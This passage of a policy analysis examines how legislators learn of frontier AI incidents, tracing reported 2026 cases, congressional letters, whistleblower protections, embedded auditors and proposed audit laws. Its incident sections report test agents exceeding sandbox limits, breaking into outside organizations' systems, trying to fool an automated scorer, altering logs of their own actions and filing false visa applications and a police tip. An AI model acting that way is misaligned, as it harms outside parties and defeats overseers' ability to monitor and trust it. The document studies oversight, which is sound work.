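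Secrecy would matter less if penalties were large enough to guarantee honesty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for "large" in both states, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the developer thought it had a one-in-five chance of being caught concealing an incident, the expected fine would be $200,000, probably less than the cost of one bad news story. In New York the fine applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

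Protection for reporters can also be too vague to encourage candor. The House proposal for the Pentagon would protect a contractor who reports in good faith only from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". A contracting officer could still read the report, look into the problem and then cancel the contract. The FAA's protection is narrower, but a pilot can tell from it exactly which penalty it removes. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, protects employees who go around their company to report dangers, but that protection does not cover the company itself.

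Legislatures could separate reports of deaths and injuries from reports of near misses. When an incident kills or injures someone, the regulator could be required to send a confidential notice naming the developer to the chair and senior minority member of one committee within seven days. Agency heads must already notify Congress within seven days when an inspector general reports a flagrant problem to them. Near misses could go to a body with no power to punish, and legislators would get only the counts, the patterns and some measure of how widely people use the systems. A state legislature may have no secure way to handle the most sensitive details, such as a method for stealing model weights, so the notice could leave those out. Because there are few frontier developers and the notices would cover only deaths and injuries, the two members would probably receive only a few a year and could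 read them all.

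## How Congress learned of the AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests. No law entitled congressional committees to be notified, so members had to rely mostly on company websites and the press.

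### From first warning to public notice

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in. In late May, one team noticed AI agents reaching the internet, which their test did not allow, and leaving messages for one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents caused an outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the outage did not realize the agents were communicating, and testing resumed after repairs.

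The AI agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11 and extended their access over the next two days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On July 16, the company announced it in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose AI agents were responsible.

OpenAI did not know at first that it had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI's security staff took a day to trace the break-in to their own test. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, ten days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its staff first saw AI agents reaching the internet.

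That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23. The next day it identified three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

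Anthropic's first search had missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for METR to review, the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions) and reported on September 9 that it had found no other case as serious.

Later that month Anthropic discovered a different kind of incident. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's test models had submitted 19 visa applications to the State Department in August and one in May. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not compromised the department's systems. Philadelphia police also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

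| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public | Delay from event to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 or 21 | July 21 | 10 days |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | 7 to 8 months |
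| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | 4 to 5 months for the earliest |

Most of the delay at Anthropic came before the company knew about the incidents. It told the victims within three days of finding the first three cases, and the public within six, but the earliest case was already between 85 and 114 days old. A legal deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have made Anthropic find the cases sooner. Anthropic took longer to report the visa applications, telling the State Department at least eight days after discovering them.

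Less is documented about when the companies told the government. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on the Hugging Face case around the time OpenAI announced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI heard of the intrusion before OpenAI noticed what its AI agents were doing. Anthropic's July account mentions notifying the three organizations and the partner that built the tests, but does not mention notifying any government body.

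### Why the companies spoke when they did

OpenAI said in its first announcement that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what AI models could now do. It also could hardly have kept the matter quiet, because Hugging Face had already published a notice and gone to the police. Anthropic was under less pressure, since the organizations it reached had not detected the break-ins. It said it had wanted to disclose quickly, and it encouraged other developers to search their records too.

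Hasty disclosure made the accounts less accurate. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, its researchers concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its haste to disclose.

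A member who had read only the July account could reasonably have decided that developers needed better-run tests. The September correction gives members a reason to ask about the models as well, and about whether a developer should release a model that behaves this way. Dozens of members had written to Anthropic a month before the correction, so they had only the earlier explanation when they wrote their questions.

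OpenAI's early account was also incomplete. In July the company wrote that its models had been looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reviewed the episode at OpenAI's request and published their findings on August 26. They concluded that the AI agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some had worked on altering the records of their own actions.

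### What members asked for

The earliest formal request on the public record appears to be a July 31 letter posted by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026). In it, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They wrote ten days after OpenAI's announcement and 20 days after the break-in began. Their footnotes cite press articles and OpenAI's posts, but no government source.

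On August 10 House Democrats sent two longer letters. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reports that 29 members asked OpenAI how it monitored its tests and whether the models had evaded its safety controls, and 22 asked Anthropic what it had changed since the break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counts 51 signatures in total, though some members may have signed both letters. The members also called for hearings.

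Both companies replied, but neither reply satisfied Representative Greg Casar, who had organized the letters. In Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complains that both companies withheld the logs he had asked for and that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. On September 2 he gave them until September 15 to do better. The questions Anthropic had left unaddressed included:

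- how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits;
- whether Anthropic had disclosed those events to any government body, affected party or the public;
- which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Anthropic's report of September 9 is relevant to the first question because the company had searched many more records by then. But the search mostly covered tests and training, whereas Casar had asked about models that Anthropic's staff use.

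The company's one good reason to withhold transcripts was to protect the organizations its models had entered. It published a redacted transcript of one case and said it would try to release others later. Protecting those organizations is less of a reason to withhold transcripts from a committee in a confidential session. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, so outsiders could examine such records without publishing them in full.

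In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter contained 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman that month to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the report the company had already published. Van Hollen's request would have helped the executive branch judge the models, but legislators would still have had to ask those agencies what they found.

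Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, 81 days after the break-in began. By the fastest measure of AI progress, a capability would have grown about 1.8-fold in that time. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified instead about the outside review's findings, including that around 700 AI agents had taken part in the break-in. The senior Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that companies may never report many such incidents.

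An invitation or a member's letter has no legal force, so the companies could refuse or answer only in part with few immediate consequences. State officials moved faster to compel answers. In late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Alabama attorney general's office sent the company a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

### The White House demand

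The White House responded to the visa applications within a day or so. On October 9, its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and help prevent a repeat. The task force's leaders said the new process "is not optional". Previously, the administration had treated its arrangements with developers as voluntary.

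Its legal basis is weak. The task force cited a memorandum of understanding between the president and the frontier developers, not a statute. Such memoranda usually record what the parties intend and often can't be enforced in court. As Curi and colleagues point out, the task force also named no penalty for a company that doesn't report. It did not define an incident or say how many hours "immediately" allows.

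The administration may not need a statute to make companies comply. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* notes that US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for 18 days in June. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceptive practices, and a senior Pentagon official, whose department buys AI models. Developers would have reason to take their demand seriously, though nobody outside the government can say what would happen if a company ignored it.

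The demand does not mention Congress. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected bodies and the public, but it did not say who should receive disclosures about other companies' future incidents. A developer could plausibly comply by telling only the task force. Legislators would then have to ask the administration for the report, which they might not know existed. Even on October 9, Anthropic's public account described the Philadelphia tip but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

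### Which channel worked first

The first public news came from a victim, Hugging Face, which published a notice for its users on July 16, five days after the break-in began. The notice belongs with complaints because OpenAI did not choose to send it, although it was not addressed to Congress. It probably also helped OpenAI trace the break-in to itself. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) drew on a conference talk by OpenAI staff and concluded that OpenAI learned it was responsible only by contacting Hugging Face. OpenAI puts more weight on its own security alert, and both probably mattered.

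One complaint led to several disclosures. OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's notice and prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found cases that no victim had reported. Members of Congress got involved only after OpenAI's announcement. The same disclosures would have happened without them, so the episode is better evidence that developers respond to one another's disclosures than that Congress has a working warning system.

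Voluntary incident reports revealed whose AI agents were responsible, which the victim could not establish. Mandatory reports might not have done better. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it. In California, lawyers could have disputed whether the AI agents' concealment met the state's test for a model deceiving its developer.

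A milestone briefing would have failed for a similar reason. A briefing triggered by a model's release would never have occurred. One triggered by the start of a large test would have been more useful, because a briefing in May could have led members to ask who was monitoring the AI agents. Even then, OpenAI could not have told them that the test had gone wrong, because it did not yet know.

The outside review was the slowest channel, but it gave the Senate hearing its most detailed evidence. It appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement and covered only July 7 to 13, so it left out the missed warnings of May and June. Legislators know about those warnings because OpenAI described them itself.

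One summer of break-ins is too little evidence to show how often any of these channels works. Like the infractions in Feinstein's data, the known cases are only those that somebody noticed. The break-ins were also easy to explain and involved famous companies, which is partly why both parties quickly took an interest. If a government office's AI system slowly gave worse answers, it would attract much less attention.

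Hugging Face was also more likely than most victims to notice an intrusion, because it is an AI company and uses AI to detect attacks. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told the Senate hearing that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and visibility to monitor their networks. If OpenAI's agents had entered one of those utilities' networks, the public might have heard nothing until OpenAI found the evidence in its own records.

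## Whistleblowers and outside auditors of AI developers

When the only traces of an incident are in a developer's own records, a committee that doesn't want to rely on the developer's account needs to hear from someone else who has seen those records. That can be an employee who decides to talk or an outside auditor the company has let in. Either can contradict the company, but the employee risks her job and the auditor risks losing access.

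### Three routes to a member of Congress

Anyone in the United States may write to a member of Congress, but whether their employer may punish them for it depends on who the employer is.

Federal employees have the strongest formal protection, because laws passed in 1912 and 1989 protect what they tell Congress. If managers retaliate, an employee can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and appeal to the three-member Merit Systems Protection Board. Either office can hold up a case. From January 2017 to March 2022 the board had too few members to decide appeals, and thousands of cases piled up. In February 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel. The 1989 act does not protect someone who gives secrets to the press, so an employee on a classified AI program has to go to an inspector general or a committee with cleared staff.

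The 1989 act does not cover intelligence officers. Under a 1998 law, an officer with an "urgent concern" reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and to forward it, in many cases to the Director of National Intelligence. The director then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the officer may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

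In 2019 this route failed at its last step. An officer filed a complaint on August 12 about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found it credible and urgent. The acting director withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition because it did not concern an intelligence activity under his authority. The committees knew of the complaint only because the inspector general told them. They received it on September 25, 44 days after the officer filed it, although the law allows only 21. The definition also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an agency's lawyers could argue that it excludes an analyst's warning that the agency trusts an AI model too much.

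No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private AI companies, but narrower laws protect some of them. Employees of publicly traded companies are protected when they tell Congress about securities fraud. Employees of Pentagon contractors are protected when they tell members of Congress about gross waste or lawbreaking connected with a contract, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The contractor law is more useful for AI because it covers dangers that don't involve lawbreaking, but it applies only if the employer has a Pentagon contract, and it does not cover work for the intelligence agencies.

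Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but releasing a risky model is usually legal, so employees who warn about one may not be protected. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter in June 2024. Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. Until that year, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after press reports. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators, and Senator Charles Grassley's office received a copy.

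British law includes members of the House of Commons on the official list of people to whom workers can report many kinds of wrongdoing or danger with legal protection. An AI worker in London therefore has a clearer way to take a complaint to her representative than one in San Francisco.

### How many people speak up

Surveys of ordinary workplaces suggest that few concerns would reach a legislator even with better laws. In 2013, the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, found that 41% of the American employees it surveyed had seen misconduct at work in the past year. Of those, 63% reported it, and 21% of the people who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. In a workforce of 1,000, that makes 410 witnesses, 258 people who reported misconduct and 54 who said they suffered retaliation. In an earlier survey, the center found that only 18% of those who reported misconduct told anyone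 outside the company, and most of them had tried inside first. At that rate, about 46 of the 258 would go outside, and only some of those would choose a legislator.

Some employees who see misconduct keep quiet out of fear. Of those who kept quiet in 2013, 34% feared retaliation from senior leaders. The center's successor reported that 79% of Americans who spoke up in 2020 had suffered retaliation, nearly four times the 2013 figure. Changes in the survey probably explain some of the increase, so the figures support the conclusion that retaliation is common but don't establish a precise rate.

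In similar surveys of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about 18% said in 1992 that they had recently seen illegal or wasteful activity, and about 11% said so in 2010. In both years, roughly a third of those who thought their managers knew about their report said they had faced reprisal or threats. Even so, employees in 2010 cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about how it would treat the person who made it. A committee can therefore encourage more reports, without a new law, by visibly following up on the ones it gets.

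None of these surveys was about AI, and they cover bullying and false time sheets as well as dangers to the public. Employees of frontier developers may be more willing to report than the average worker because they can easily find another job, or less willing because they may hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares.

### Protection written for AI workers

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing covered employees who report that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the inquiry, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general must give the Legislature an annual summary, without names, of these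 employees' reports.

The act's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming transcript has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The danger also has to meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, and an employee who wanted to report the Hugging Face break-in as a danger would have had to argue that it did. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a "federal authority" and certain people inside the company, but not to state legislators. Lawyers could dispute whether a member of Congress is a federal authority.

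Grassley's bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would settle that dispute by naming members and committees of Congress as recipients. It would protect employees and contractors across the industry who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and sue if it did not decide in time, and an employer could not make her waive the right. Congress has not passed it. In June 2026 two House members included similar provisions in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, but left them out when they turned the core of that draft into a bill in July. The July bill would set up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an AI incident to the Commerce Department, but it would not stop a company from firing an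 employee for using it.

Until such a law passes, many workers depend on company policy. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith and confirms that staff may go to government agencies. It gives four examples, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general, but none is a legislature. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, rated OpenAI's the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none at the time. The protection also depends on the employer's willingness to follow its policy, because the company initially decides whether it has kept its own promise.

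### Doubts that reached Congress through Axios

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether future models should stay inside the companies. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

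A legislator who read the article learned something that no milestone briefing or incident report would have included, because nothing had been released and nobody had been hurt. But she could not tell how many people "many" meant, what the tests had shown, or whether the doubters worked on safety or had only heard about the tests secondhand. Because they were anonymous, she could not question them either. Anonymity also made it less risky for them to speak, and in the formal models a signal is weaker when sending it carries less risk. The companies' replies help somewhat, since both treated the worry as a reason they might move more slowly.

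A committee can sensibly use such an article to decide whom to ask next. It could offer confidential interviews to staff at both companies, but SB 53 might not protect staff who give them, and it almost certainly did not protect those who talked to Axios. The alternative is to send in an outside auditor.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR roughly the same access as its own risk staff. The team gets company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. The company compares these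 outsiders to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

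These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which of their nonpublic facts appeared, and METR acknowledged that its need to stay on good terms with them had shaped the process. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

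METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work. It is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This avoids one of the two problems in Gujarat, where factories both chose and paid their auditors. But Anthropic still chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

METR's first large report under close access examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, up to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published it a week later, on November 5. This suggests that an audit can be quick when the auditors already have close access.

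The redactions were much broader than a reader of the October announcement would expect. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from this report, not just a few categories, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR was still able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A committee that wants to rely on the next report should ask which redaction terms applied to it.

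Even so, METR added information missing from Anthropic's own account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. One of its leading indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

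In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A legislator who had only the August report would have learned of that disagreement 113 days after the date it concerned. By the fastest measure of progress, a capability would have more than doubled in that time.

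Critics doubt that METR can be a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few people, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and ties that would disqualify an accountant. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. The November report answers part of this criticism, because METR published a finding that Anthropic's public wording had obscured, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. If METR reported something that could cost Anthropic billions, only concern for its reputation would stop Anthropic from taking the laptops back.

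### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had promised to do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes a narrower arrangement in which four organizations will each examine a defined subject, with the access that subject requires. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

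| Assessor | Subject | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions of confidential information; facts from staff interviews need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), then its monitoring systems | Redactions of confidential information |
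| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | Redactions, and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What the inner workings of models reveal during training | Publishes lessons as the work goes on; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

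The ban on publishing results about internal models limits legislators most, because the employees in the Axios article were worried about those models. Transluce will examine at least one internal model. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but does not answer to voters.

Apollo Research has more people and more time, with a team of six for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But if an engineer tells Apollo in an interview that a monitoring system often fails, Apollo cannot publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo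 can report that it declined. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it gives insiders who talk to an assessor no assurance that the public will hear what they said.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four good choices and welcomes work that OpenAI did not have to allow, but finds that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Safety researchers told NPR much the same about the program as a whole (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By December 4, before reporting anything, Apollo had warned that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to reach any finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

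An assessor's warning that it could not see enough is useful to a legislator because it comes early, is hard to dispute, and gives her a precise question to ask the company. The findings will take longer. Transluce should finish its six-week assessment around mid-January 2027 and Apollo its four-month one around March, not counting any redactions or delays. The armed services committees draft their bills around that time, so a delay of even two months could set Congress back a year.

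### Audits that the law requires

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI so far rest on agreement, but Illinois has made audits mandatory. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315, which the state enacted in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed it. A capability that doubles every three months would grow 64-fold in that time.

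Developers cannot end a statutory audit when they dislike the result. How useful the audit is to Illinois legislators will depend on whether the state or the developer picks the auditor, and on whether legislators see the auditor's findings or only a statement that the developer complied.

Compliance audits have a narrow purpose. OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which drew on the Illinois bill, would have large developers hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their safety rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security + Technology, is a close reading of that proposal. Khan objects that such an audit tests whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions fair. Khan adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team could be faster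 and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The FRONTIER Act would bring audits into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, with four co-sponsors from both parties. It had not become law by early December. The bill sorts developers into three groups:

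- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.
- The largest, about five companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verification organization that assesses them continuously.

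Incident reports would be due within 72 hours, and the definition of an incident is broader than California's. It would cover theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody was hurt. The July break-in would probably have qualified. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it, so the deadline would not have sped up disclosure in that case, but it would also have applied to a company that wanted to stay silent.

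A verification organization would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. The bill would create an Under Secretary to receive the reports but would give that official no subpoena power or funding, and the Secretary could fire the official at will.

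The most valuable provision for legislators may be a small one, under which GAO would report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. These reports would help members judge how far to trust the auditors' findings, though they would not include the findings themselves.

The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those of California, New York and Illinois. If it passed in 2027, the Illinois audits might never take place. Khan's warning about OpenAI's proposal applies here too. If Congress cancels the state laws before the federal system has its methods and staff, neither will work in the meantime.

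### The government's own tests

The federal government already tests some models before release. An executive order of early June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to require a license.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

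The body best placed to examine unreleased models reports to the executive branch, which is not sharing the results. Members of Congress can't find out from public sources which models the government tested, what it found, or how it decided that a withdrawn model could return. Because the framework rests on an executive order, no statute sets a reporting cycle or gives Congress a right to the results. Committees would have to ask for them, and they have little leverage until the next appropriations bill.

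A milestone briefing would suit this program well because each test has an end date and a result. Congress could require a confidential notice to two committees within 30 days of every completed test and within a week of any request to delay or withdraw a model. The notice could describe the outcome without describing the dangerous capability. Officials would probably object that companies volunteer their models on the understanding that the results stay private. That objection has some force as long as the framework really is voluntary, but much less after June 12.

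OpenAI's proposal would require testing before release, but the government's evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing. Under OpenAI's proposal, a legislator would need the findings quickly, because the only remedies left would be publicity and a new statute.

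### Who may see the evidence

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic refused to give the House of Commons committee on business, science and trade either the unredacted version of METR's November report or the information omitted from it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, had written to the company a week earlier about the missing evidence. In her reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the head of the company's UK office gave the same reason METR had already reported, which was that the information could help other developers.

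The strongest argument for confidentiality is partly about safety. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and details of how one company is accelerating could help its rivals accelerate too. Other details could help criminals. A company would also show its evaluators fewer internal documents if it expected all of them to reach a committee, and METR would have seen less of the private risk report, or none of it. Readers still received METR's main conclusions, which Anthropic did not block and broadly agrees with.

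White also conceded the main objection, that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Before the report appeared, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside review cannot yet replace published evidence. Accountants certifying a company's books know what the books should contain, as does everybody else, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Nor do AI companies make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The field can develop standards only if other researchers can see the evidence and argue about what it means. The November report supports her argument, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Legislators who read the report are therefore trusting METR's judgment about ambiguous data that nobody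 else may examine.

The dispute over what the public should see doesn't settle what legislators should see. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is that rivals might learn something, and a committee meeting in private is not a rival. It can leak, and Byrne's committee does not normally handle secrets, but both Parliament and Congress have other committees that do. Khan, writing about company reports in general, proposes filing a confidential unredacted version with a regulator and naming somebody to rule on disputed redactions. Khan also points out that categories such as trade secrets and proprietary information are broad enough to cover almost anything. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows that a complete confidential copy is practical, since one already goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require a second copy to go to a regulator or to cleared committee staff.

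A congressional committee could also use its existing subpoena power to make METR, which is based in Berkeley, testify about what it saw. A private nondisclosure agreement does not generally excuse anyone from a congressional subpoena. The documents may be only on Anthropic's laptops, in which case the committee would have to subpoena Anthropic too. If METR volunteered this evidence, it would risk losing access to every developer it works with, but a subpoena would leave it no choice. The developers might then share less with the next evaluator, which is a good reason to reserve subpoenas for cases where a redacted finding would decide a vote.

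## What these designs suggest for supervising AI agents

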